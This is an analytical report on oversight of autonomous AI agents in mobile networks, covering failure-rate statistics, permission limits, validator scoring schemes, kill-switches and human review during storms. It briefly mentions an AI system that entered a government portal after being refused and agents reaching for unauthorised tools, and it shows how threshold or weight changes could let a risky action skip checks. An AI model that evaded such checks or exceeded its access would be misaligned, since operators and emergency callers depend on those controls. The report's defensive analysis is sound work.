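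Certification would let an outsider judge whether an agent can be trusted. NGMN reports a discussion of "AI agent driver's licenses" but says that the industry is still debating how to measure and certify trustworthiness. A short test would reveal less about an agent than about a driver. A driving examiner can learn a lot in under an hour because people who handle ordinary traffic sensibly tend to cope with unfamiliar roads as well. An agent may handle thousands of ordinary cases well but fail on an unusual one, and every copy is likely to fail in the same way.

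The certificates that TM Forum offers or plans have a narrower scope. Only evaluators who have completed its training may submit an assessment for its existing validation of autonomy levels, according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. That validation establishes how much a network does by itself, not how often it makes a harmful mistake.

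TM Forum is also working with Accenture on a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, which will benchmark companies' governance and trust procedures, as Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* reports. TelecomTV's *Mauritius Telecom and TM Forum pioneer trusted model-as-a-service for the AI-native telco* describes a third scheme, which would certify how a company sources, controls and measures its AI models. Good procedures make failures less likely, but an operator could earn both certifications without knowing its agent's failure rate.

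### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that every change an agent makes has the same chance, p, of causing a failure, and that one result does not affect another. The chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, an operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials do not prove that it is.

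For the fifteen successful firewall upgrades at Optus, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 18% on the failure rate. Engineers locked the gateway for the sixteenth upgrade, unlike in the earlier ones, so the fifteen successes were weaker evidence about it than the formula suggests.

The next table shows how many trials an operator would need. The last two columns assume no failures, and the storm column counts each storm as one trial.

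| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Time at 100 changes a day | Time at three major storms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 3 days | 100 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 30 days | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 300 days | 10,000 years |

An operator can observe 30,000 routine changes in less than a year. Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough depends on how often the agent acts and how much harm each failure does. At 1,000 changes a day, that rate would mean a failure about every ten days. This might be tolerable if each failure slowed some video streams for a minute, but not if each one blocked emergency calls. To apply NGMN's standard of trusting the AI as much as a skilled human, an operator would need the same figures for its engineers.

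T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 automatic antenna adjustments during Winter Storm Fern, the same number as in the table. Even if none had caused a failure, they would not have ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, because adjustments to neighbouring cells in the same storm share the same weather, software and damaged equipment, and so tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose they came in groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (99 × 0.1), or 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 2,750 independent trials, enough to rule out a failure rate of roughly 1 in 900 if none failed. Without results for 911 calls, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the adjustments caused no failure.

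If monitoring detects only half of the failures, an operator needs 60,000 apparently clean trials instead of 30,000 to support the same conclusion. Bilal and colleagues advise researchers to report both the number of safety failures and the number of opportunities for failure, and to use conservative intervals for rare events instead of claiming zero risk.

An agent can also finish a task by doing something it shouldn't. Pearce mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its first request had been refused. This didn't happen in a telecoms network, but an operator who judged agents only by whether they finished the task could count a similar episode as a success. Bilal and colleagues want forbidden actions reported separately, so that a high success rate cannot hide them.

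Real storms are too rare to provide most of the evidence about emergencies, so it has to come from simulations and deliberate faults. Bilal and colleagues describe a hypothetical test of 40 network changes, 20 of them harmful. The agent rolls back 18 of the harmful changes and 2 of the harmless ones. Its overall rollback rate of 50% is useless as a measure of safety, since an agent that chose at random could match it. The 90% success rate on harmful changes is more informative, but with only 20 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

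They also propose measuring whether an agent stops when it lacks the evidence for a diagnosis. In another invented example, the agent faces 50 incidents with enough evidence and 50 without. It stops in 42 of the cases that lack evidence and 6 of those that have enough. Its score is the difference between the two rates, 84% − 12%, or 0.72. An agent that always stopped or never stopped would score zero. In a disaster, when damaged equipment sends no measurements, this ability may matter more than skill at diagnosis.

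Simulations can test an agent on thousands of storms, but the results apply to a real storm only if the simulator reproduces what makes storms dangerous. Nobody at Optus had expected ordinary calls to recover while emergency calls did not, so a simulator built on the same assumptions could have wrongly shown the gateway change to be safe. Test results are an even weaker guide to real use if the model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

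### Updates and changed conditions

The 3/n calculation applies to one system under one set of conditions. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and the documents it consults. Bilal and colleagues warn against crediting the model alone with a result that the whole combination produced. By the same reasoning, changing any of these parts can change the failure rate, even if the agent keeps its name.

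An operator that updates the model every month and lets the agent make 100 changes a day gets about 3,000 trials of each version. Even if none of them fail, the operator can't show a failure rate lower than about 1 in 1,000 for the current version, however many years the agent has been running. An agent that learns while it works is harder to assess because there is no clear point at which one version ends. NGMN notes that such an agent may no longer pass a certification it passed before.

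Discarding an agent's trial record after every small update may be too strict. If the new version makes the same decisions as the old one in 5,000 recorded cases, the old trials are probably still some evidence of how it will perform. But the danger is in cases where the versions differ, and the recorded cases may not reveal these because they include few emergencies. An operator could give the old trials partial weight, though how much would be a matter of judgement. According to NGMN, the industry still lacks common performance indicators and rules for promoting agents to greater autonomy.

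An agent's test results can become outdated when the network changes, even if the agent doesn't. Many of the phones in the Optus outage lost time searching for 3G networks that had closed, so a test from before the closure would have missed that delay. A storm changes conditions faster, as power fails and measurements stop arriving. Bilal and colleagues recommend testing agents on pairs of cases, one normal and one with missing measurements or outdated instructions, and reporting how far performance drops. If it drops sharply, the agent's record in normal conditions should not count as evidence for giving it authority in a storm.

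### Confidence without proof

TM Forum's chief executive told a conference in Copenhagen that 72% of enterprises claimed high trust in their AI agents but only 18% could offer regulator-ready evidence, according to Developing Telecoms' *TM Forum* (2026). The figures appear to come from a survey of telecoms operators, not enterprises in general, that TM Forum ran with IBM's Institute for Business Value. *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, by TM Forum's chief analyst, Newman, describes the respondents as AI decision-makers at 130 operators.

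Newman also reports that 72% of operators were confident their AI was trustworthy, but that only 14% of all operators could produce evidence for an outsider to review. The 18% may be a share of the confident operators only, since 18% of 72% is about 13%. TM Forum's *Trust and assurance the key to scaling AI deployments* refers to 130 leaders at operators, so some of them may work for the same company. The respondents assessed themselves, and TM Forum has an interest in reporting a shortage of proof because it is developing certificates for trustworthy AI. Still, respondents have little reason to understate their own evidence, so the true share may be lower than 14%.

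The researchers expected operators to be deploying AI faster than they could write rules for it, but found that the rules roughly kept up with deployment. But most operators lacked evidence that their systems followed the rules. Newman compares this to a driver who knows the speed limit but has no speedometer. Operators are still under strong pressure to deploy. One operator's chief AI officer told TM Forum, "I've never seen risk appetites of boards be this massive", and said that boards would take on the risk for the sake of a press release. IBM's Rakhee Chachra said that regulation was associated with better preparation for AI risks, though this kind of survey cannot show that regulation was the cause.

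Evidence that an agent follows its operator's rules also doesn't show that it rarely fails. An operator among the 14% might be able to show a regulator that every change had the right approval and stayed within its permitted range, but still have far too few trials to estimate a useful upper limit on the number of lost emergency calls.

The survey covered people who make decisions about AI, so its results do not show what callers or call takers think. Confidence among callers and call takers would also not be good evidence that a network agent can be trusted, because most callers rarely dial an emergency number and call takers hear only from the people who get through.

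## Limits on what an agent may do and checks before it acts

An operator that cannot show how often an agent fails can still limit the damage from a failure by giving the agent fewer powers and checking its decisions before they reach the live network. Suppliers and researchers have proposed many such checks but have measured only a few, mostly in simulations and laboratories.

### Identity and permissions

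An operator can limit an agent only if its systems can tell that agent apart from other software and staff. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes *workload identity*, a verifiable identity that lets a piece of software prove what it is without a fixed password. If the agent misbehaves, the operator can cancel its credentials without locking out anyone else. When one agent delegates to another, permissions should narrow at each step, so that a sub-agent asked to read a radio cell's alarms cannot also retune the cell.

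Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. This rarely happens in practice, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), and agents often pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Developers are tempted to give an agent many tools at the start because its value lies in its flexibility. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate limits on which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs them, what values it may enter, how much data it gets back, and what it may pass on to a sub-agent. An energy-saving agent might have permission to lower transmit power in 40 named cells by at most 3 decibels between midnight and 5 am, but not to switch a cell off.

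One such system has been used in production, though in a cloud provider's network rather than a mobile operator's. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026), written at Microsoft, describes controls on more than 20 agents. Each request carries the credentials of the person who delegated the task, the agent's identity, and the circumstances, such as the incident under investigation. The agent can do only what all three allow. For instance, a rule might let it query devices in three data centres, and only during an active incident.

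These agents cannot change network equipment themselves. They recommend a fix and pass it to a playbook, a set sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. Configuration changes need elevated rights that expire within eight hours. Several people must approve the riskiest changes, and an agent cannot start that approval process.

Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded 1,474 playbook runs and no unauthorised changes. The controls blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate requests. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their remit, sometimes because the model had hallucinated a capability. These are the company's own figures, and they show that the controls prevented unauthorised changes, but not whether the authorised changes were good. Authorised changes can still cause harm, as at Optus, where people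 had authorised the gateway change that cut off emergency calls.

Tying an agent to a person can also leave the agent unable to work on incidents at night, because the person must have an active session. If an operator solved this by letting agents use a day-shift engineer's session, the record would name someone who was asleep. Knowing who delegated a task doesn't establish whether that person could have prevented the failure.

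A valid identity also does not guarantee good behaviour. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a tool that recommends antenna settings and starts to drift after a faulty model update. Its supplier notices and restricts the tool in its own systems, but another supplier's agent keeps following the recommendations because no standard exists for passing on the warning. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, who work at Ericsson, propose a shared trust status that every supplier's systems could read. They have tested it only in simulation. An investigator could use such a status to establish when the first supplier lost confidence in its tool and whom it told.

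The rights to read, propose and execute can also belong to different parties. TM Forum distinguishes recommending a configuration from implementing it, and argues that an agent's permissions should reflect how far its actions reach and how easily someone can reverse them. Bilal and colleagues want a proposed change to take a structured form that software outside the model can check. Such a proposal would name the cell, the old and new settings, the reason, and how to undo the change. The party with the right to execute then makes the final decision. That party may be an engineer or a company that has let a program decide on its behalf.

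### Trial runs on a digital copy

An operator can test a proposed change on a digital twin, a software copy of its network, before making it on the live network. Swisscom, Switzerland's largest operator, began trying this after a routine routing change passed its laboratory tests and then caused an outage. *Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) reports that a missing routing value sent traffic round in a loop, and that the laboratory tests had missed the effect on a dependent service. The account comes from Swisscom and from Cisco, the supplier that developed the testing system. In a four-month trial, Cisco's agents planned tests for the same change and ran them on the copy. The tests failed, then passed after the team corrected the configuration.

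The team knew beforehand what had gone wrong, so this one success is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar faults. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026), also from Cisco and Swisscom, gives fuller results for a closely related system. The researchers recreated two past incidents on a laboratory replica with 25 routers, and the system rejected the faulty change every time. In eight invented scenarios, it blocked 94% of faulty changes, but only 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty.

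The second figure implies that the system also blocked more than half of the sound changes, because the tests paired each faulty change with a sound one. Most changes in a real network are sound. If 1 in 100 were faulty, about 98% of the system's refusals would be false alarms, and engineers would have good reason to stop reading them. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, and newer models may do better.

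The system did worst on an error in a backup path, which it caught only 60% of the time. Such errors matter a great deal for emergency calls, because most of those calls failed to connect by another route during the Optus outage. A copy of the routers alone would also leave out the phones, and the way phones searched for another network affected the outcome of that outage.

Digital copies of networks can be accurate where the rules are well known. *Digital Twin*, from the independent laboratory EANTC, reports tests in which a copy predicted how traffic would reroute after a link failed. When the testers broke the link on real equipment, traffic rerouted as predicted.

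If a change fails a trial run on a copy of the network, the trial leaves a written warning, and anyone who releases the change afterwards has knowingly overruled it. The trial can reveal only the failures that the copy is complete enough to reproduce, so the person who chooses what the copy includes also determines which failures can be found.

### A score for every decision

*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) proposes matching the check to the danger of each decision. Sharma works for Ericsson, which supplies networks and agents. The design intercepts a decision after the agent makes it and before management software turns it into a command. Requests that only read data pass without a check. The management software independently determines whether a request would change anything, so a compromised agent cannot disguise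 a shutdown as a read-only request.

The software scores every other decision on six dimensions, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. The maximum is 21.

| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1: one piece of equipment | 4: whole network | 1 |
| Type of action | 0: read | 4: shut down | 1 |
| Service affected | 1: simple connected devices | 4: emergency | 1.5 |
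| Agent's autonomy | 0: gives advice | 2: acts by itself | 1 |
| Reversibility | 0: immediate | 2: irreversible | 1 |
| Recent pattern | 0: normal | 2: contradictory changes, or a burst from several agents | 1.5 |

The total determines the check. Operators can change the weights and the thresholds.

| Total | Level | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | Carry out the action and log it |
| 5–8 | Medium | Compare it with permitted ranges and fixed rules |
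| 9–12 | High | Ask one independent validator |
| 13 and above | Critical | Ask three validators; two must agree, or all three if the action affects an emergency slice |

A validator is a separate program, such as another AI model or a set of rules, that returns "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain". A "disagree" result must include a reason.

Sharma's example is an agent that saves energy by switching off idle cells. It correctly finds a cell with no traffic, but that cell is the only one in its area that carries the emergency slice. The action scores 1 for affecting a single cell, 3 for deactivation, 4 × 1.5 for the emergency service, 2 for an autonomous agent, 1 for a delayed reversal and 0 for a normal pattern:

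1 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13

This is just enough for the critical level, so all three validators must agree. The first, a set of rules, approves the action because the cell is idle. The second, an AI model, rejects it because no other cell there carries emergency traffic. The third rejects it because it would break a commitment on minimum coverage. The system blocks the action and notifies staff.

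### How little it takes to change the result

The example has exactly the minimum score for the critical level. An engineer setting up the scores could reasonably class switching off a cell as immediately reversible, since another command can turn it back on. The total would then be 12, and a single validator would decide. If that were the first validator, the area would lose its emergency coverage. The next table applies Sharma's default weights to this and other variations.

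| Variation on the example | Total | Check |
|---|---|---|
| As Sharma scores it | 13 | Three validators |
| Deactivation counts as immediately reversible | 12 | One validator |
| Agent counts as supervised | 12 | One validator |
| Agent cuts the cell's power to almost nothing instead | 11 | One validator |
| Network has no slices | 10 | One validator |
| No slices, supervised agent, immediately reversible | 8 | Ranges and fixed rules |

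In a network without slices, the service score defaults to 2, the value for ordinary mobile broadband. Callers still depend on the cell, but its score no longer reflects its use for emergency service. Even with slices, the score can be wrong if the records are inaccurate. Optus's asset inventory, for example, listed the firewall involved in its outage as low risk.

The score also doesn't account for whether other cells cover the area. The deactivation in the example is dangerous because none do, but an emergency cell with five overlapping neighbours would also score 13. The score only triggers a review by the validators, two of which happen to have coverage information. Sharma suggests a much simpler safeguard for operators with few validators, a fixed rule against deactivating the last cell that serves an emergency slice. An operator could apply this rule to every request, whatever its score,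 and it would block the deactivation in the example as long as the coverage map was correct.

The AT&T outage of 2024 suggests a further problem with the scope score, which counts the equipment that an action targets. One new element was enough to disconnect AT&T's network nationwide. People made that change, but if an autonomous agent had activated one new element in a network without slices, and the action counted as immediately reversible, the total would have been 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 8. A check of permitted ranges might or might not have caught the misconfiguration.

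Restoring service can score as high as removing it. Switching an emergency cell back on scores 11 if the action is immediately reversible. If several agents are acting on that cell at once, as they might after a storm, the pattern score adds 3, for a total of 14, and all three validators must agree before the cell is switched on. Operators can exempt planned operations from the pattern score, but this would seldom cover storm repairs because they are rarely planned.

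Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move a decision to another level, and recommends a trial period in which the system only logs what it would have done. The paper reports no empirical evaluation, so nobody knows how often the design would block harmful or useful actions, or how long the validators would take. Sharma compares the design's features with a list of known attacks and with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Whether network agents count as high-risk under the Act is a separate legal question.

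### When validators are missing

Sharma's rules for missing validators conflict. One passage requires the system to refer high and critical decisions to staff whenever the validators have not agreed. Elsewhere, a high-level decision falls back to the check of ranges and fixed rules if the operator lacks a sufficiently different validator. A critical decision falls back to a single validator if too few respond in time, and the system blocks the action and alerts staff only if none responds.

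Under the weaker rules, two validators in the example could time out and leave the decision to the one that checked only traffic. If no single validator were suitable, the request could drop to the medium level, where it passes with a note in the log if the operator has set no limits for that setting. Validators are more likely to be unreachable when a storm has damaged the network, which is also when people most need emergency coverage. For any action that could remove that coverage, the stricter rule would be safer, provided that someone is on duty to receive the referral.

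Even when all the validators are present, they can still miss a mistake, because they need to differ in only one of model design, training data and method, not all three. Three models with different designs could all approve the same mistake if they learned from the same outdated coverage map.

Network functions that must react within a second have no time to consult validators. Sharma proposes giving these functions a stored list of permitted ranges and sending anything outside those ranges to the slower system. Software checks for suspicious patterns only after the action has taken effect.

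### Decisions that go out of date

A decision that is safe when an agent makes it can become dangerous a few minutes later. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) proposes a form of runtime assurance, meaning independent checks on an automated system while it operates. The system stores each decision as an action, the assumptions behind it, and the other parts of the network it depends on. The decision is valid only if the network still satisfies those assumptions and nothing important in those other parts has changed. The system checks this again just before execution.

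In one example, an agent decides to switch off a carrier, a block of radio spectrum, because demand is low and nothing else needs it. Before the change takes effect, a second agent forecasts a surge in traffic. The first agent's decision was correct when it was made but is no longer valid. The assurance system can accept a decision, modify it, delay it, reject it, or roll it back if it has already taken effect. Here it modifies the decision by lowering the carrier's power instead of switching it off.

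An AI model cannot reliably list its own assumptions, so the design collects them from the operator's rules, the conditions at the time of the decision, any explanation the model allows, and the model's past behaviour. If the list is incomplete, the system can treat the decision as valid only while the recorded conditions stay the same. That would not have protected Sharma's emergency cell, which was idle when the agent chose it and would have stayed idle, so the recorded conditions would still have held. Someone would have had to write down beforehand that another cell must cover the area. Sharma's scoring at least calls for a closer look at anything labelled as an emergency service, but it has no step for rechecking an outdated approval.

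Belter and Głąbowski also point out that a digital twin predicts what an action will do, but someone still has to decide whether to allow it under current conditions. Their design is conceptual, and they report no measurements.

Two related designs have results, though not from live networks. Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessOpsAgent*, built 600 test cases in which some measurements were missing, outdated or contradictory. The right response was to make the change in 200 cases and to wait, retry or ask a person in the other 400. Their agent gives each measurement an age limit and treats any calculated value as if it were as old as its oldest input. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this reduced the rate of unsafe changes to 10.3%, from 82.2% for the safest system they compared it with. The improvement is large, but the same team wrote the test and the agent, and both follow nearly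 the same rules. Even 10.3% would be far too high for equipment that carries emergency calls.

Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, tie each approval to a version of the network's configuration. If another agent changes that configuration before the command is released, the system blocks the command. This delays some commands. In an emulated radio network, 77.3% of commands arrived on schedule, and immediately resending blocked commands raised this to 89.9%. A command to restore emergency coverage may be useless if it arrives late.

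### Agents with conflicting goals

The simplest conflict between agents is over a single setting. An energy-saving agent tries to lower a cell's transmit power while a coverage agent tries to raise it, the case studied in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026). Researchers call this a direct conflict, and *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) lists two other kinds. In an indirect conflict, agents change different settings that affect the same result. In an implicit conflict, the settings have no obvious link, and the conflict may become apparent only when service gets worse.

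Sharma's system detects only direct conflicts. If one agent tilted an antenna down while another lowered the power of the neighbouring cell, each change could pass its own check, but the road between the two cells could still lose coverage. An independent check that covers more of the network can help. In one simulated run in *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks* (2025), a verifier agent blocked a traffic transfer that would have relieved one cell but overloaded its neighbour.

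When two decisions conflict directly, Sharma ranks them first by the service affected, with emergency traffic at the top, and then by urgency, the agent's record of reliability, the operator's rules, and order of arrival. Putting the operator's rules fourth is odd, because an agent with a good record could then override a rule that staff wrote for exactly that situation. Operators can change the order, but they would still need a way to settle conflicts between two agents that both serve emergency traffic. Belter and Głąbowski list conflicts between equally critical goals as an unsolved problem.

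Some conflicts end without intervention. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether a drop in signal will last, then tolerates the conflict, waits, or intervenes. In simulation, this avoided 30% of unnecessary interventions while keeping a statistical guarantee on signal strength. The guarantee still allows occasional periods of weak signal, which is reasonable for video but harder to defend for emergency calls.

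Most of this research concerns applications that act within a second. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026) finds few studies of conflicts between slower applications, such as Sharma's energy-saving agent. In one of these studies, agents wait a minimum time between changes and ignore small differences so that they do not keep reversing each other.

### Who chose the limit

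Suppose an operator finds that validators are delaying its energy savings and raises the critical threshold from 13 to 14. A single validator can then approve switching off the emergency cell in Sharma's example. If the cell is switched off a month later, the agent and the validator will both have worked as designed, and the cause will be the new threshold. Sharma's design requires people to authenticate themselves before they change such a policy, and logs each change. An investigator could find out who raised the threshold and ask what they knew. If the trial period had already shown emergency cells scoring exactly 13, raising it would be hard to defend.

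In the system that Malik and colleagues describe, each team sets the rules for its own tools, and a reviewer must approve every change. When the company moved to this arrangement, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Teams can now grant useful permissions sooner, but they can also loosen a limit within a day. The arrangement depends on every team knowing enough about security to write sound rules, which its designers list as a limitation. If a team without that knowledge writes a bad rule, whoever assigned the team that job shares the responsibility.

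The supplier also influences the decision through the default weights. Sharma gives service criticality a weight of 1.5 but offers no data to support that number over 1 or 3. With a weight of 2, the emergency cell would score 15, and only one change in the table, the missing slices, would bring it below 13 on its own. An operator can rely on the supplier's judgement by keeping the default or use its own by changing it, and either choice is on record before anything fails.

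Operators may also have to explain limits that were too strict. If a safety rule required three validators to approve switching a cell back on, and they took an hour to agree during a flood, the rule would leave people in the area without coverage for that hour.

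## Human override and fallback when an agent goes wrong

If validators take an hour to agree that a cell should come back on during a flood, an engineer has to be able to overrule them. Override gives a person four powers: to approve or refuse an agent's action beforehand, to veto it within a time window, to stop the agent, and to restore the network's earlier state. An operator can have one without the others. For example, an engineer who can stop an agent may have no quick way to restore the cells it switched off.

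Much of the evidence on override in telecoms comes from outages at Rogers, Optus and BT, which had human or conventional technical causes. Evidence on how people respond to a machine's advice comes from a Danish trial with emergency dispatchers.

### Approve, veto, stop, restore

| Power | What the engineer must see | Time available | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | What would change, which checks failed, how to undo it | As long as the action can safely wait | Routine approval; risky changes that skip review |
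| Veto | The notice, and when the window closes | The length of the window | Nobody reads the notice |
| Stop | What harm the agent is doing, and which step it is on | Until its next harmful action, perhaps seconds | Half-finished changes; other agents that keep running |
| Restore | Which change did the harm, and the last settings that worked | As little as possible, since calls are failing | Too many recent changes; no route to the equipment |

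When an agent needs approval to act, nothing changes until an engineer agrees, so the only harm from a slow answer is losing the action's benefit. That loss is small if the action would save energy but large if it would restore coverage. Bilal and colleagues argue that good approvals depend on whether the engineer can see, under realistic time pressure, the scope of the change, any failed checks, the remaining uncertainty and the rollback triggers.

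Senior reviewers cannot stop a faulty change that is never sent to them. On 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a large Canadian operator, deleted a filter from some of its routers during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. The deletion brought down the core network, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk algorithm had lowered the rating to "low" by the sixth phase because earlier phases had succeeded, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator. The change therefore needed no laboratory test or higher approval. A reputation score that gives an agent more freedom after each success could remove human approval in the same way.

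With a veto, the agent announces its next action and goes ahead unless someone objects. This suits actions that are probably right and shouldn't wait for a busy engineer. But silence counts as consent, as it did for Nokia before the 2025 Optus outage, and an engineer may be silent because they are busy with another alarm.

A change is safer if it is undone automatically when nobody confirms it. A router with automatic rollback returns to its earlier configuration if the engineer loses contact with it and doesn't confirm the change within a set time. Rogers had not set this up on the routers involved, although Xona Partners thought it unclear whether rollback would have helped on the ones with the faulty configuration. If an agent makes the change, the confirmation should come from elsewhere, such as a successful test call to the emergency number, because an agent that has misjudged a change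 will probably also confirm it.

Staff can restore the earlier state only if they know what to undo. Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, and its staff suspected two of them. They first focused on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding the core routers with data. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

An agent could make a harmful change much harder to find. At 5,000 actions a day, it would make about 52 changes in 15 minutes, the time between Rogers's mistake and the failure of its core routers. Undoing all 52 might be quicker than finding the harmful one, but some could be repairs that callers now depend on.

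Bilal and colleagues suggest testing recovery against a deadline, which is 60 seconds in their hypothetical rollback test. They want researchers to report the slowest recoveries as well as the median. The median could be 20 seconds even if one rollback in twenty took an hour.

### Stopping an agent partway through a change

The NGMN Alliance calls for kill-switches that engineers can activate by hand and that also activate automatically, for instance when network performance crosses a limit, an agent runs out of control or someone breaches security. It specifies that the system must shut down in a controlled way that protects the live network and saves all operational data, including logs, rather than crash instantly.

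Stopping an agent abruptly can leave a network change half finished. Suppose an agent is powering down a cell at night. It lowers the cell's transmit power, then extends the coverage of a neighbouring cell to fill the gap. If an engineer cuts the agent off between those two steps, people in the gap have no signal. In an orderly stop, the system would refuse new tasks, finish or reverse the current step, return control to conventional software, withdraw the agent's permissions and store its log. The order matters because an agent that has already lost its permissions cannot restore the cell's power.

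If an attacker controls the agent, it may need to be stopped immediately, because another minute of work could do more damage than an abrupt stop. Separate software with its own permissions would then have to make the network safe. NGMN also wants an agent's access rights to be short-lived, for example by expiring on a timer. Expiry would eventually stop an agent that ignored the shutdown command, but expiry in the middle of a change would cause the kind of sudden stop that NGMN wants to avoid.

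A stop also has to reach every agent involved, because stopping only a supervising agent could leave its sub-agents carrying out their last instructions. Bilal and colleagues note that different teams can control different tools, and they recommend a written record of who has authority over each one. Without that record, a radio engineer who sees calls failing at 3 am may have to search for a colleague who is allowed to stop the core network's agent.

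Automatic stops can themselves cause an outage, as happened at Optus on 8 November 2023. A software upgrade in the international network of its parent company, Singtel, sent Optus a surge of routing information, according to BTW Media's *Optus and the outage that made emergency calling a carrier accountability test*. The data exceeded safety limits on Optus's core routers, which then isolated themselves. Optus's chief executive told senators that a fail-safe that "our team was not aware of" had shut down all 90 routers at the same time, as the Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency* records. The shutdown cut off about 10 million people, the figure in ABC News' *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024).

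A storm can lower network performance across a whole region, so a kill-switch that triggers when performance falls below a limit could stop every repair agent there within minutes and leave engineers with all the unfinished work. An operator could reduce this risk by stopping agents one area at a time, or by requiring some sign that an agent caused the drop before stopping it.

Engineers also need interfaces to see and use these controls. NGMN reports that many of these interfaces, mostly dashboards, do not exist yet. NGMN reviewed existing standards and found too little on how engineers receive escalations and how they check, override or adjust a running agent's decisions. It warns that this could lead to inconsistent safety practices. For example, one supplier's stop button might freeze the network as it is, while another's reverses the last change. An engineer in charge of both agents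 would have to remember the difference during an outage.

### How much one engineer can review

In a hypothetical example, an operator's agents take 5,000 actions a day and escalate 2% of them, or 100, to one engineer. At five minutes each, the reviews take eight hours and 20 minutes, which is longer than a normal shift even with no breaks or other duties.

If the reviews arrived evenly over 24 hours, they would take about 20 minutes of each hour. But operators often schedule changes at night, when fewer customers notice a fault. If 60 of the 100 reviews arrived between midnight and 5 am, one engineer on duty would have to spend all five hours reviewing.

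A storm increases both numbers. Damaged equipment gives the agents more to do, and missing measurements give them more reason to ask for help. The table is based on the assumption that the number of actions triples and the share of escalations rises to 10%.

| | Ordinary day | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Share escalated | 2% | 10% |
| Reviews | 100 | 1,500 |
| Total time at five minutes each | 8 hours 20 minutes | 125 hours |
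| Time per review with two engineers on duty around the clock | 29 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

The escalations would also come in bursts. If 200 arrived in the first hour and two engineers could clear only 24 an hour between them, the last would wait more than eight hours for review. With a ten-minute veto window, the time to veto would run out for almost all of them before anyone had looked at them.

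Engineers who fall that far behind may reject everything, which leaves repairs undone, or approve everything, which makes the review pointless. The operator might still formally meet a legal requirement for human oversight, and an engineer might later take the blame for a decision that nobody could have made well in two minutes.

Before the storm arrives, the operator can reduce the number of reviews by suspending optional work, such as energy saving, and by grouping escalations that share a cause, so that 40 cells without power produce one review instead of 40. After the Rogers outage, Xona Partners recommended software that suppresses unnecessary alarms so that staff can focus on important ones. But someone has to decide which alarms are unnecessary, and a filter that hid alarms during planned work could have hidden the first alert of the 2025 Optus outage.

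### How well people check machines

Engineers can review a proposal poorly even when they have enough time. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Bilal and colleagues list it among the reasons that human approval fails, along with fatigue, misplaced trust, time pressure and confusion about who is in charge. They expect that after long periods without trouble, engineers who supervise a self-running agent will lose track of the network's state and intervene late. They also warn that repeated requests with little information encourage people to approve by habit. If one in a hundred escalated proposals were dangerous, an engineer who reviewed 100 a day would need to catch about one among 99 sound ones.

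Experience may change the kinds of mistakes people make. According to Bilal and colleagues, junior staff may benefit from an agent's step-by-step guidance but be less able to notice a plausible error. Experienced staff may notice subtler errors but lose more time to long explanations.

There is little direct evidence for any of this in network operations. Bilal and colleagues found no study mainly about how people work with an operational language-model agent over a long period. In some studies, the engineers responsible for an incident rated whether a model's diagnosis seemed correct or readable. Those ratings cannot show whether the same engineers would still check carefully after six months of good diagnoses.

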